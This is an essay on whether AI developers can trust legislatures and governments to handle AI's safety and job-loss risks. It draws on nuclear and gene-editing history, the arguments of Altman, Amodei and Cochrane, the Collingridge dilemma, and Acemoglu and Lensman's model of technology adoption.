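# Can political institutions be trusted to govern transformative technologies? The record of developers who relied on them

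## What it means to leave a technology's risks to political institutions

People who build powerful technologies often expect governments and voters to handle some of the consequences, such as accidents, misuse, lost jobs and new concentrations of wealth. Some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb wanted an international authority to control it. The heads of artificial intelligence (AI) companies now speak in similar terms. In April 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published five commitments under the title *Our principles*. He began by saying that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not only from AI labs.

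It is hard to say how much that commits OpenAI to. The words "not only" leave the labs among those who decide. Altman does not specify which decisions count as key, which processes he means, or what OpenAI would do if a legislature chose something the company thought foolish. The same principle also promises everyone access to AI, but a person can use ChatGPT every day and have no say in the rules or in what OpenAI builds next. *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, notes that the principle pairs access with democratic decisions, and finds it unclear how such decisions would work in practice while AI labs spend millions on lobbying.

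### Deference, legitimacy and trust

Altman's principle, on its strongest reading, is a developer's promise to leave a decision to political institutions and accept the result even when the developer disagrees. A developer is the person, laboratory or company that creates a technology. Political institutions are legislatures, executives, courts, regulators and international bodies, along with the elections and public procedures that authorise them.

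A company that follows a rule only when its own analysis agrees is not deferring to anyone. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, whose account appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), argued that a legitimate authority's order replaces some of a person's other reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. A teacher who sets homework, for example, expects the students to do it because she set it. Raz allowed that even a legitimate authority may not order just anything, so deference can have limits. OpenAI sets at least one in its *Principles for national security partnerships*, where it declines to support the use of its tools for mass domestic surveillance. A developer can announce such a limit in advance and still defer, but a limit it introduces only after losing a vote looks more like a veto.

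The usual reason given for why a company should accept a decision it thinks wrong is legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind others. Social scientists who follow Max Weber use the word for people's belief that a government has that right. A survey can measure this belief, but it can't establish whether the government has the right. Legitimacy is also distinct from skill. In *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows what should be done therefore has authority over other people. OpenAI's engineers may understand a model far better than any senator does, but on Estlund's argument, that alone gives them no right to decide how much risk the public should bear.

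Raz separated legitimacy from results less sharply. He held that the normal way to justify an authority is to show that people comply better with the reasons they already have when they follow its directives than when they follow their own judgement. If he was right, a regulator that reliably makes things worse has a weak claim to obedience, and governments' record with new technologies is relevant to judging their legitimacy as well as their results.

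Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is a property of the person or institution trusted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes trusting someone as accepting the risk of being let down while counting on that person to be both competent and willing. Governments can lack either competence or willingness. A ministry that wants to pay redundant workers may be unable to find them, and a legislature may decline to tax a windfall even though it could. Trust is also usually limited to a particular task. A state that inspects reactors well may retrain clerks badly, so there is no general answer to whether governments deserve trust with AI.

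This account doesn't fully fit developers, because someone who trusts ordinarily bears the risk personally. When a company relies on Congress to look after the people whose jobs its products replace, those people bear most of the risk, and they had little say in the company's decision.

### Why developers hand over job losses more readily than accidents

A safety risk is the chance that a technology injures people or damages property through accident, misuse or loss of control, as when an AI model helps someone build a pathogen. A distributional risk is the chance that a technology makes some people worse off, through lost jobs, lower pay or concentrated wealth, even if it works as intended. For example, bookkeepers could lose work to a model that does it flawlessly for a few dollars a month.

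Altman treats reducing AI's harms differently from sharing its gains. He accepts that OpenAI has a responsibility to build and deploy AI in a way that minimises harm. For sharing the gains, he looks to governments, which "may need to consider new economic models", while the industry's role is to build infrastructure and make AI cheap. But he also expects periods when OpenAI will have to work with governments and international agencies on serious safety problems before it goes further.

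The difference makes sense because only governments can set taxes, benefits and labour law. A laboratory can test, delay or withdraw a model, but it cannot tax a rival's profits, extend unemployment insurance, or oblige an insurance firm to give notice before software replaces its claims staff. It could give away its own money, but it could not make its competitors do the same. The people who built a model also know most about how to test it for dangerous behaviour, but they have no special knowledge of what a society owes to someone whose trade has disappeared.

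Self-interest may be another reason. A safety rule restricts what the developer can sell, while a call for new economic models costs it nothing unless legislators respond with a tax.

Some measures are best left to governments because only they have the legal power to take them, but having that power doesn't mean they will use it. A developer also can't hand over the whole matter, because it still chooses the pace. A company that releases a model this spring instead of in two years gives legislatures less time to prepare, whether for layoffs or for accidents.

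### Four acts of reliance

Leaving a technology's risks to political institutions can mean informing the public, asking for rules, obeying rules, or holding back until rules exist. These actions are easier to check than "leaving it to democracy", which is too vague to compare with anyone's behaviour. A developer can do any one of them without the rest, and some require far greater sacrifices than others.

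Informing the public means telling officials and voters what the technology does, including its problems, early enough to affect a decision. Altman makes a narrower promise, to be open about changes in OpenAI's principles. He also defends "iterative deployment", which means releasing successively more capable systems to give society time to understand and adapt to each one. This informs people, probably more vividly than any white paper, but they learn from a product that is already on the market.

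A company commits itself to little when it asks for rules in general terms. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) endorses "thoughtful regulation", rigorous testing and strong safety standards, which few companies would publicly oppose. The bills a company backs, and where its money and its executives' money go, are better evidence of its position. In the same statement, OpenAI denies giving to any super PAC (a fund that may spend without limit on elections) and describes its president's support for the political group Leading the Future as personal.

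A developer's compliance with a rule is weak evidence that it defers to political institutions if it would have done what the rule requires anyway, so compliance with rules it opposed is more informative. A company can challenge such a rule in court and still defer if it accepts the judgment, since courts are political institutions.

Holding back demands the greatest sacrifice, because rivals may carry on. Biologists did it in the 1970s, when they suspended certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. AI researchers have found it harder. Michael Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, notes that even many of those who signed a 2023 call for a pause in AI development ignored it. A developer may also pause without waiting for political institutions. Altman's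 possible pauses would last until OpenAI and its partners had sufficiently solved a problem, rather than until a legislature acted.

### What past technologies can show

Whether governments justify this kind of reliance is partly a historical question, and much of the discussion draws on nuclear history. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from that history. She searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy papers, then followed up their reference lists. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear case. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging properly with any nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and works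 that argued only for extending existing law to particular AI applications such as weapons. These criteria would probably have excluded a short piece that rejected the whole comparison, so the 43 works can't be used to measure how widely the comparison is accepted.

Hatz sorts the proposals into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. None of these covers wages or unemployment, though a few of the proposals would share AI's benefits among countries. Nuclear history is therefore mainly evidence about safety risks, and evidence about distributional risks has to come from the history of mills, factories and trade.

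Critics of the nuclear analogy point out that AI is software, that private companies build it, and that it has uses across the economy. Hatz replies that much of what scholars take from nuclear history does not require a close resemblance. Scholars borrow concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hesitate to seek AI dominance because rivals could attack the systems they would need. They also draw warnings from events such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union, on one reading, saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance. And they cite the radical plans of the 1940s to persuade people to consider radical plans today.

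This is a fair defence of the literature, but it is less help in judging whether governments can be relied on, because a useful concept or a broader sense of what is possible is not evidence of how governments behave. The warnings are evidence, but each depends on a claim about causes. If the Baruch Plan failed for some other reason, it doesn't support the lesson about locking in an advantage.

Vermeer's comparison of four technologies should help, though they are not a random sample. Vermeer chose them mainly because influential people already wanted to apply similar rules to AI, and also because they differ from one another.

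| Technology, in Vermeer's classification | Risk to safety or security | Both civilian and military uses | High barriers to competing | Physical assets that governments can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Internet | No | Yes | Falling over time | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No (as of the 1970s) | No | Yes |

The internet's "no" for risk reflects what its early developers could see; concerns about safety and national security came much later. Vermeer draws three themes from the four histories. Rules held only as long as the people concerned agreed on norms. Governments controlled objects better than knowledge. They could track fissile material and weapons tests, but American export controls failed to stop cryptographic software from spreading. For the technologies with the greatest impact, public and private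 bodies had to work together. Vermeer writes that AI as a whole resembles all four technologies "and none of them", but concludes that rules like those for nuclear technology might suit AI that is dangerous, costly and dependent on hardware that inspectors can monitor, that the internet's might suit low-risk AI, and that those for genetic engineering might suit AI that is cheap but dangerous.

Vermeer counts a bad outcome as a governance failure only if it results from a breach of existing controls. By that definition, a government that never makes any rules cannot fail, yet inaction is what a developer who relies on government has most reason to worry about.

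Scientists observed the moratorium on genetic engineering in the 1970s, but in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies from edited embryos, in breach of Chinese regulations and after public warnings from other researchers. Vermeer observes that the earlier community was small and kept to technical questions of safety, whereas the later debate involved more people, more money and harder ethical disagreements. Because all of these changed at once, comparing the two cases can't show which of them explains the different outcomes.

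A deeper problem is that nobody can rerun a case under a different arrangement. Vermeer lists the slow spread of nuclear weapons among the clear successes of governance. President John F. Kennedy had predicted that 15, 20 or even 25 nations might have them by the 1970s, but only ten states have ever acquired them, and South Africa dismantled its own. Treaties may explain part of the difference, but so may deterrence, the cost of a bomb programme or a poor forecast.

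Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, treat the Baruch Plan as to some extent a single observation, since one large shock could have changed the outcome. They advise putting less weight on that outcome than on how officials took in information, formed beliefs and devised strategy. The evidence on these steps is also uneven, because historians have written much less about the Soviet side than the American. Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, has more to compare, because all five major powers of the Second World War attempted a bomb. He still likens their history to a traveller's account of a nearby land, which offers useful hints but can't replace a map. The five programmes also only let him compare efforts to build the weapon, and there is no similar set of attempts to compare with the negotiation over the Baruch Plan.

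Some analogies also get the history wrong. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centered on disagreement about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses was, and that states had to negotiate it. On her account, the line was less clear than people often claim when they contrast nuclear technology with AI.

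Other kinds of evidence can fill part of the gap. An economic model can compare early and late regulation directly, but only under the assumptions its author chose. Statistical studies can compare thousands of people who lost established jobs with similar people who kept theirs to estimate the harm from losing a job, at least for the kinds of job loss that have already happened. Surveys measure trust rather than trustworthiness, and they measure it imperfectly. The philosopher Onora O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, observed that people who say they distrust an institution often keep using it, and that where they have no alternative, neither their words nor their behaviour proves much. The conduct of developers and governments shows whether they keep their word when doing so puts them at a disadvantage, though their motives usually have to be inferred.

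## Arguments for and against deferring to political institutions

Few people set out the case for deference in full. Its parts are easiest to find in the debate over human gene editing, where scholars were arguing in 2015 about who should decide. Put together, they make an argument with four premises:

1. People whose lives a technology will seriously change have a claim to a share in deciding what happens with it.
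2. Technical skill gives nobody authority over social questions, such as which risks are worth running or who should pay for the losses.
3. Voters can remove officials who decide badly, but they usually cannot remove a company's founder.
4. Political institutions, for all their faults, are the best means people have of exercising their claim.

Developers should therefore leave social questions about their technology to political institutions and accept the answer.

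The claim that people should have a share in decisions about a technology is most plausible when they cannot opt out of it. A shopper can decline to buy a new phone, but a bookkeeper has no such choice when an employer buys a model to do the books. Scientific American's *Should We Alter the Human Genome?* (2020) makes this kind of argument about genetic changes that children inherit. It concludes that everyone whose life such changes would irrevocably affect should be represented in the decision, including patients, religious communities and future generations.

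The premise about skill is consistent with experts knowing more. In 2015 a group of biologists and ethicists called for a moratorium on inheritable gene editing, and said that experts would have to educate the public before an informed discussion could begin. Two scholars of science and society and a biomedical engineer replied in *Human genetic engineering demands more than a moratorium* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha 2015) that the technical details of CRISPR, the tool that made such editing practical, do not determine how people should act. Estlund's expert/boss fallacy is the general form of this point. A legislature still needs biologists to explain what can go wrong with an edit, and it will choose badly if it ignores them.

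Removing officials is slow and often indirect. American voters cannot dismiss a federal judge or regulator, though they can dismiss the politicians who make the appointments. They cannot remove a company's leaders even indirectly. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, pressure from staff and investors brought him back within days, and the public had no part in either decision.

Most of the disagreement is over whether political institutions are the best means available. Someone could accept the rest of the argument and still refuse to defer to a legislature that never acts, or to a government that would use the technology against its own citizens.

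### Slow legislatures and the "law lag"

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He writes that Congress can take several years to act, and that AI could go from a toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in that time. Legal scholars call this the pacing problem, which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change.

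Some writers conclude that formal law will have to take second place to "soft law", meaning informal and experimental arrangements. *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium*, a paper from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, argues that soft law has become the normal way to govern technology because Congress has fallen behind and agencies are overwhelmed.

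That may be a fair description of what happens, but a slow institution doesn't lose its authority to whoever moves faster. If a court takes three years to decide which of two farmers owns a field, neither acquires it in the meantime. But a developer who waits for instructions may not get them in time and will have to act provisionally. The developer should then prefer steps that a legislature could later undo.

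Legislators can also write laws that make regulators act faster. Karen Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, wants Congress to give an expert agency specific duties and firm deadlines, with default rules that take effect automatically if the agency misses one. Congress has used this approach before for hazardous waste. Under her proposal, citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the rules, so enforcement would not depend on how vigorously one agency acted. She also cites a plan from Senator Mark Kelly that would give federal experts six months to publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires.

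But Congress has to pass the statute before any automatic rule can work, and passing statutes takes a long time. Kornbluh's own account of American agencies is also discouraging. The Supreme Court has let the president dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. The government's AI testing centre has a budget of about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion overseeing drugs.

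Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, two of the critics of the gene-editing moratorium, also criticise the broader view that law trails behind science. The University of Oxford's announcement of its 2025–26 Clarendon Law Lectures describes this as the view that facts and artefacts come first and norms afterwards, and says scholars of science and technology studies have shown that it "profoundly misrepresents" how law and science are related. Jasanoff argues in *Law, Science, and Technology* that law shapes the conditions in which people invent things, through intellectual property, liability for injuries and ideas about acceptable risk. An AI laboratory, for example, relies on company law, copyright and contract long before any legislature debates an AI bill.

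Some apparent lags in the law are also choices by officials not to use powers they already have. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), an essay for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Jasanoff, Saha and Hurlbut point out that the US National Institutes of Health has "march-in" rights over patents on inventions it helped to fund. The agency had never used them, even where the pursuit of profit had put treatments out of patients' reach.

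Other lags come from letting experts decide when a law is needed. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to recommend rules for recombinant DNA, and scientists have since used the meeting as a model in which experts define the risks first and the public and its representatives then respond. According to *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), Jasanoff, Hurlbut and other critics object that this leaves publics and regulators "forever playing catch-up". If they are right, deferring to experts helps to cause the lag that people then cite in its favour. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) adds that self-regulation may win scientists autonomy in the short run but has ended in "reactive distrust". It is hard to tell how much self-regulation contributed to that distrust, because the disputes over genetically modified crops were also about trade, farming and the conduct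 of particular companies.

The criticism supports holding legislators partly responsible for a technology if they shaped its industry through patent and liability law. But they may still need years to write a rule for models that change every few months.

In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, also thinks that existing law does more than people suppose, but he draws nearly the opposite lesson. He argues that general law on fraud, contracts and injuries already covers new technology, so legislatures should seldom write special rules for it. He expects such rules to favour large incumbents, invite selective enforcement, and go out of date because agencies find them too laborious to revise.

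Dickinson would have developers answer mainly to judges after a harm instead of to regulators before it, which is not a call for them to defer less. This approach suits cases such as a chatbot defaming someone, but not a catastrophe, because no defendant could pay for the damage. It also offers little to people who lose their jobs, since replacing staff with cheaper software is usually not a legal wrong.

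### Effects that nobody can foresee

John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, would not want legislatures to hurry even if they could. The economist Daron Acemoglu had warned that disrupting complex social relations can have unforeseen consequences, and that it would be risky to leave entrepreneurs to safeguard institutions. In an essay excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, Cochrane agrees that the consequences are unforeseen, but replies that regulators can't foresee them either and so are in no position to prevent them. He would rely on competition and the rule of law, and on the press, universities and civil society to notice problems as they occur. The essay's thesis, as quoted in Stanford Law School's *The Digitalist Papers*, is that "it is AI regulation, not AI, that threatens democracy".

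In a later podcast for the libertarian Cato Institute, Cochrane applied the argument to jobs. He said people have predicted mass unemployment from one invention after another, and those who lost their work found other things to do. In his view, governments can respond to job losses if and when they appear. He worries more about a rule requiring official permission to release models. He argued that officials would use it to censor what chatbots tell people, and that companies that had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in AI would welcome it as protection from new rivals.

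This is a strong argument against detailed rules for imagined harms, and Amodei supplies evidence for it. He reports that several times, when Anthropic wrote voluntary safety requirements for its own future models, requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were missing from the list. He gives a similar reason for why Anthropic backed transparency laws in 2025 instead of stricter ones.

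The argument is weaker against general preparation. A town can pay for a fire brigade without knowing which house will burn, and a legislature can extend unemployment insurance without knowing which trades will shrink. Waiting also carries a risk, because a technology becomes harder to change once people depend on it (the Collingridge dilemma). Some of AI's effects can already be foreseen. Amodei writes that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in 2026, removed any doubt that AI endangers computer security. Cochrane's favourite comparison, aviation, supports both sides. He says that nobody told Orville Wright which way to put the flaps on his aeroplane, and that people fixed safety problems as they arose. But part of the fix was a regulator that tests aircraft before they carry passengers, and Amodei uses it as his model for AI.

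Cochrane still doesn't side with developers who want to decide for themselves. He urges people to trust democracy and distrusts unaccountable technocrats. He also gives AI companies' views on employment no special weight, since people who are good at training neural networks aren't necessarily good at understanding labour markets.

### Abuse of power and Amodei's middle position

A developer who leaves a decision to a government may also give it the means to abuse its power. Amodei gives two examples: a fully automated drone army could carry out an unlawful order that trained soldiers might object to, and an AI could infer the most private details of citizens' lives from data that government agencies can already buy legally.

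The best reply is that a government can make rules for a technology without possessing it, just as a state can license pharmacies without running them. Legislatures and courts can also restrain an executive, so a developer who fears a president can still defer to a statute or a court ruling. But this reply gives nobody a reason to obey a government that has escaped those restraints, and an official who can block a model can threaten to do so for political ends. Amodei wants the US government to have the power to block models, but would limit it to four named risks and add protections against favouritism.

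He concludes that AI "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies" and that both need checks. He expects very capable AI to give whoever controls it enormous power, perhaps too suddenly for existing constitutional safeguards to hold. He thinks AI could get around the limits on the state that democracies have spent centuries building. He also considers companies dangerous, citing the East India Company and the American Gilded Age as cases in which firms grew powerful enough to capture the state or act like one.

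Amodei would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and subject any military use of them to courts and legislation, perhaps by giving judges or a legal panel an off switch. He would also stop government agencies from buying personal data in bulk, and give anyone facing adverse government action access to an AI at least as capable as the government's. He wants companies to face binding safety rules and to have more separation of powers than private firms usually do. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, and he thinks the industry should go further.

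Amodei has since added an international element to his position. The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, quotes a CBS interview from September 2026 in which Amodei was willing to give up the technology to "the right combination of governments". Pressed on whether he meant handing over the company, he was unsure, but favoured some kind of oversight or joint governance by several democratically elected governments, which would be "the work of years". He worried that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could.

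Someone who believes in deference can accept nearly all of Amodei's checks on the state, because they are statutes and court powers that political institutions use to restrain one another. But most of those statutes don't exist yet. Until they do, a company that objects to a lawful government use of its technology can rely on little besides its own refusal, which is closer to a veto than a check. The trust doesn't solve this problem, because voters don't choose its trustees. Joint oversight would give the final decision to a body above any single government, but it would also make the overseers harder for any one electorate to remove. Amodei thinks his "country of geniuses" is likely if AI keeps improving at its present rate for another year or two, and governments would probably still be negotiating joint oversight by then.

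Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the companies' side of the bargain would achieve much. He was answering a September essay in which Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded evaluators", outside experts with employee-like access who would verify that the company keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators at Anthropic would work beside people earning perhaps five times as much, and he expects them either to apply for jobs there or to be outmatched by the staff they check. He likens the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts.

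Karpf bases his prediction on incentives, and he has no record of embedded evaluators at AI companies to test it against. His better point, taken from another critic, is that a company can withdraw any authority it grants voluntarily. He is less fair when he writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei asks in the June essay for mandatory third-party testing and for a government power to block models. Karpf also complains that Amodei supports only rules that give Anthropic an advantage. That may be true, but such rules could still be good.

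### People without a vote, and the choice to build

Political institutions may leave out many of the people a technology affects. A call-centre worker in Manila who loses her job to an American model has no vote in American elections. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) describes the same separation between control of AI-driven robots and their effects on society. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) finds a "catastrophic mismatch between leverage and interest" among those who could govern AI. Having a vote may not be enough either. Dickinson expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, because they are organised and the public is not.

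Developers represent these people even less. The worker in Manila has no say in who runs OpenAI, whereas her own government can at least bargain with Washington. Companies sometimes consult the public. Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, brought together about 1,000 Americans to help revise the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour. But as Lovely notes, the companies alone decide whether and how to use such advice. Poor representation is therefore a reason to repair or add to political institutions rather than leave the decision with a developer. This reply would fail if legislators did only what AI companies wanted, because deferring to them would then leave the decision with the companies.

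Lovely's main objection is that developers who let governments set the rules for AI have still decided for themselves to build it. He argues that for a technology as transformative as Amodei expects, a legitimate democratic process would start with whether to build it at all. He writes that no one voted to build it and that no one would.

The same complaint came up over gene editing. After the Chinese gene-editing experiment of 2018, the American national academies and Britain's Royal Society set up a commission to plan a pathway for editing human embryos. The Scientific American essay objects that this prejudged whether anyone should edit them. In 2011, Germany had considered whether to allow a related procedure, genetic testing of embryos before implantation. Eleven members of its national Ethics Council wanted to forbid it, and the other 13 approved it only under tight conditions, as parliament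 then did. Jasanoff and her co-authors cite this to show that a free society can refuse a technology. But Germany was deciding whether to permit an existing procedure, which is easier than stopping an invention that several countries are racing to complete.

The best answer to Lovely is in Cochrane's phrase "a government of rights, not of permissions". People in a free society don't need a vote before they invent something, and there was no referendum on the aeroplane. A legislature that dislikes what developers are doing can forbid it. Kornbluh notes that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones.

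This is a good answer for most inventions. It is much weaker for a developer who, as Lovely says of Amodei, pursued a technology while believing that it threatened human extinction, because freedom to invent does not normally include freedom to gamble with strangers' lives. A late ban is also harder to pass than an early one, since by then jobs, savings and military plans depend on the product. Lovely's view of how the public would vote is a guess, but his objection doesn't depend on it, because even a public that would have said yes never had the chance. A developer can still be right to defer on how to manage AI, but can't present that deference as the public's consent to building it in the first place.

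### Lost jobs and catastrophic accidents

The case for deference is stronger for unemployment and inequality than for catastrophic accidents, partly because developers' expertise is in how their models fail. Some objections to deference are also weaker for these economic problems. An unemployment benefit gives a state less power to abuse than control over which models exist. Delay also does less harm, because a benefit that arrives a year late still helps the people who receive it, while a safety rule adopted after a catastrophe cannot help those who died in it.

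Even if help eventually comes, the delay can do great harm. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* distinguishes observational, institutional and distributive lags, and a displaced worker may have to wait through all three. Official statistics can miss a change in the tasks that make up a job, so legislators learn of it late, take time to respond, and then need more time to get help to workers. Amodei fears that an economy could get stuck in a state of very fast growth and extreme inequality. If the people who gain most turn their wealth into political power before a legislature acts, voters may not be able to correct the mistake at the next election.

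Developers who leave distribution to government can also end up neglecting it. In *CRISPR Democracy*, Jasanoff and her co-authors observe that researchers acknowledge the unfair distribution of health resources but tend to treat it as "someone else's business". Insulin was the first major medical product of recombinant DNA, and 35 years after the biotechnology company Genentech produced it, some Americans still couldn't afford it. Scientists and companies had influenced the research priorities, patents and prices that helped determine who would benefit. A developer that leaves taxes and benefits to legislators is still responsible for such choices.

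People have at least as strong a claim to decide about accidents, because nobody can compensate them for being killed. But safety law usually sets a minimum, and a company that takes more care than the law requires does not override anyone's decision. If its engineers believe that a model could help someone start an epidemic, the lack of a law against releasing it does not excuse the company for doing so. A company can do much less beyond what the law requires about inequality, since it cannot tax anyone. It therefore has good reason to leave most of the response to unemployment to political institutions, but much less reason to leave them the whole responsibility for preventing a catastrophe.

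## Economic models of late regulation, capture and unequal gains

### The Collingridge dilemma

Cochrane would have governments wait until a technology's harms appear. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, explained why that can be too late. A technology is easiest to change while it is new, but people don't yet know enough about its harms to justify controlling it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote his conclusion that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". For example, governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before requiring cleaner ones, and by then carmakers had factories to protect.

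Collingridge saw some hope of controlling technology. He advised societies to prefer technologies whose mistakes are quick and cheap to correct, and to keep several alternatives available, even if that means losing some economies of scale. He was wary of projects such as nuclear power stations and the space shuttle, which need long lead times, large units, a lot of capital and specialised infrastructure. AI only partly fits that description. Its data centres are enormous, but a company can quickly withdraw a model from its own servers. It cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Collingridge also wanted the people a technology affects to share power over it. Genus and Stirling object that he never explained how to identify those people or how they would gain influence.

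The dilemma has been less severe than its starkest versions suggest. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new engine emits pollutants that chemists already understand. They also did well with nuclear power, Collingridge's leading example, because people feared the dangers enough that operators built in several layers of protection. They did worse when the harm depended on how people chose to use a technology, or when one name covered many loosely related capabilities. The article puts AI in the latter group. It also concedes that regulation often caught up only after the damage had begun, which counts as success only if the damage can be repaired.

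### Learning before the damage is permanent

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) focuses on irreversible damage. It models an economy of many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have serious harmful uses, such as disinformation, cyberattacks or mass unemployment, which the paper calls a "disaster". If that happens, some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. In the model, the damage is proportional to the technology's capability, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it.

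Before any disaster, a sector should switch only if the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck:

α·Q_N − Q_O > μ·λ·η × [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)·Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ]

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology (quality Q_N, adjusted by α for how well it suits the sector) instead of the old one (Q_O). On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The term in square brackets is the lasting loss if the sector can't switch back, which is the old technology's output that it gives up plus the amount by which damage (δ) exceeds the new technology's output. The growth rates g and the discount rate ρ convert future losses into present values.

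Waiting helps because each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance that one is coming. Suppose people initially think there is a 20% chance of a disaster and that, if one is coming, it will take 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, their estimate falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. The sectors with the least to lose should therefore adopt the technology first, and the more dangerous ones should follow as confidence grows. If every sector adopted it at once, many would be unable to switch back when they learned of a disaster.

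Acemoglu and Lensman also find that a faster-improving technology should eventually spread more slowly if its potential damage exceeds its benefits. Faster improvement makes a disaster worse, and it puts more of the technology's benefits in the distant future, so a short delay sacrifices relatively little. This is a useful reply to anyone who treats rapid progress as a reason to hurry, but when the damage is smaller than the benefits, faster improvement does favour faster adoption.

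In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, complete adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 if it grows 1.8 points faster. These figures are illustrations, not a timetable for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage would be one to five times a sector's output and that half the sectors would be unable to switch back. They get the 20% chance of disaster by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk. They also start the two technologies at equal quality, which leaves little to gain from switching early. If the expected wait for a disaster is two years instead of 20 and nothing else changes, the same equations give complete adoption in about 12 years instead of 40 in the slower-growth case.

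Another assumption is that society learns about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. If people learn mainly from use, some early adoption is worth its risk, which is Altman's case for iterative deployment. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge this and suggest that it might justify experiments in a few sectors. That would support releasing a model to a limited group, but not releasing a product that hundreds of millions of people can use on its first day.

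A private firm makes the same calculation but counts only the part of the damage it would suffer itself, so it switches too soon. Firms may also switch in the wrong order, because the uses that do society the most harm may do the firms themselves very little. A social media company, for instance, could profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy.

The remedy in the model is a tax equal to the expected damage that each firm ignores. A single tax rate for every sector can slow adoption but can't correct the order in which sectors adopt the technology. To correct the order, Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which low-risk sectors choose freely while the most dangerous ones have to wait. Officials would need at least a rough idea of which uses are dangerous. Cochrane doubts that they can know even this much, and Collingridge's dilemma suggests that they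 will know least early on, when the knowledge would be most useful.

### A release decision in numbers

A simpler example, with illustrative numbers, shows how much a legislature can lose by acting late. A company has a product that would earn 20 over two years if released widely now, with a 20% chance of causing irreversible harm of 100. It could instead run a one-year trial that earns 2 and risks harm of only 10. If no harm appears, the company releases the product widely in the second year and earns 10. Unlike in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people here learn by using the technology.

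| Choice | Expected earnings | Expected harm | Value to society | Value to a firm that bears a tenth of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide release now | 20 | 20% × 100 = 20 | 0 | 20 − 2 = 18 |
| One-year trial first | 2 + (80% × 10) = 10 | 20% × 10 = 2 | 8 | 10 − 0.2 = 9.8 |

Society does better with the trial, but wide release is worth 8.2 more to the firm, so it releases widely. If a legislature starts work on the day of release and needs two years to pass a law, by then the firm has earned its 20 and any harm has happened. The law can't reverse the harm. The prospect of the law doesn't change the firm's choice either, because everything the firm cares about happens before the law takes effect.

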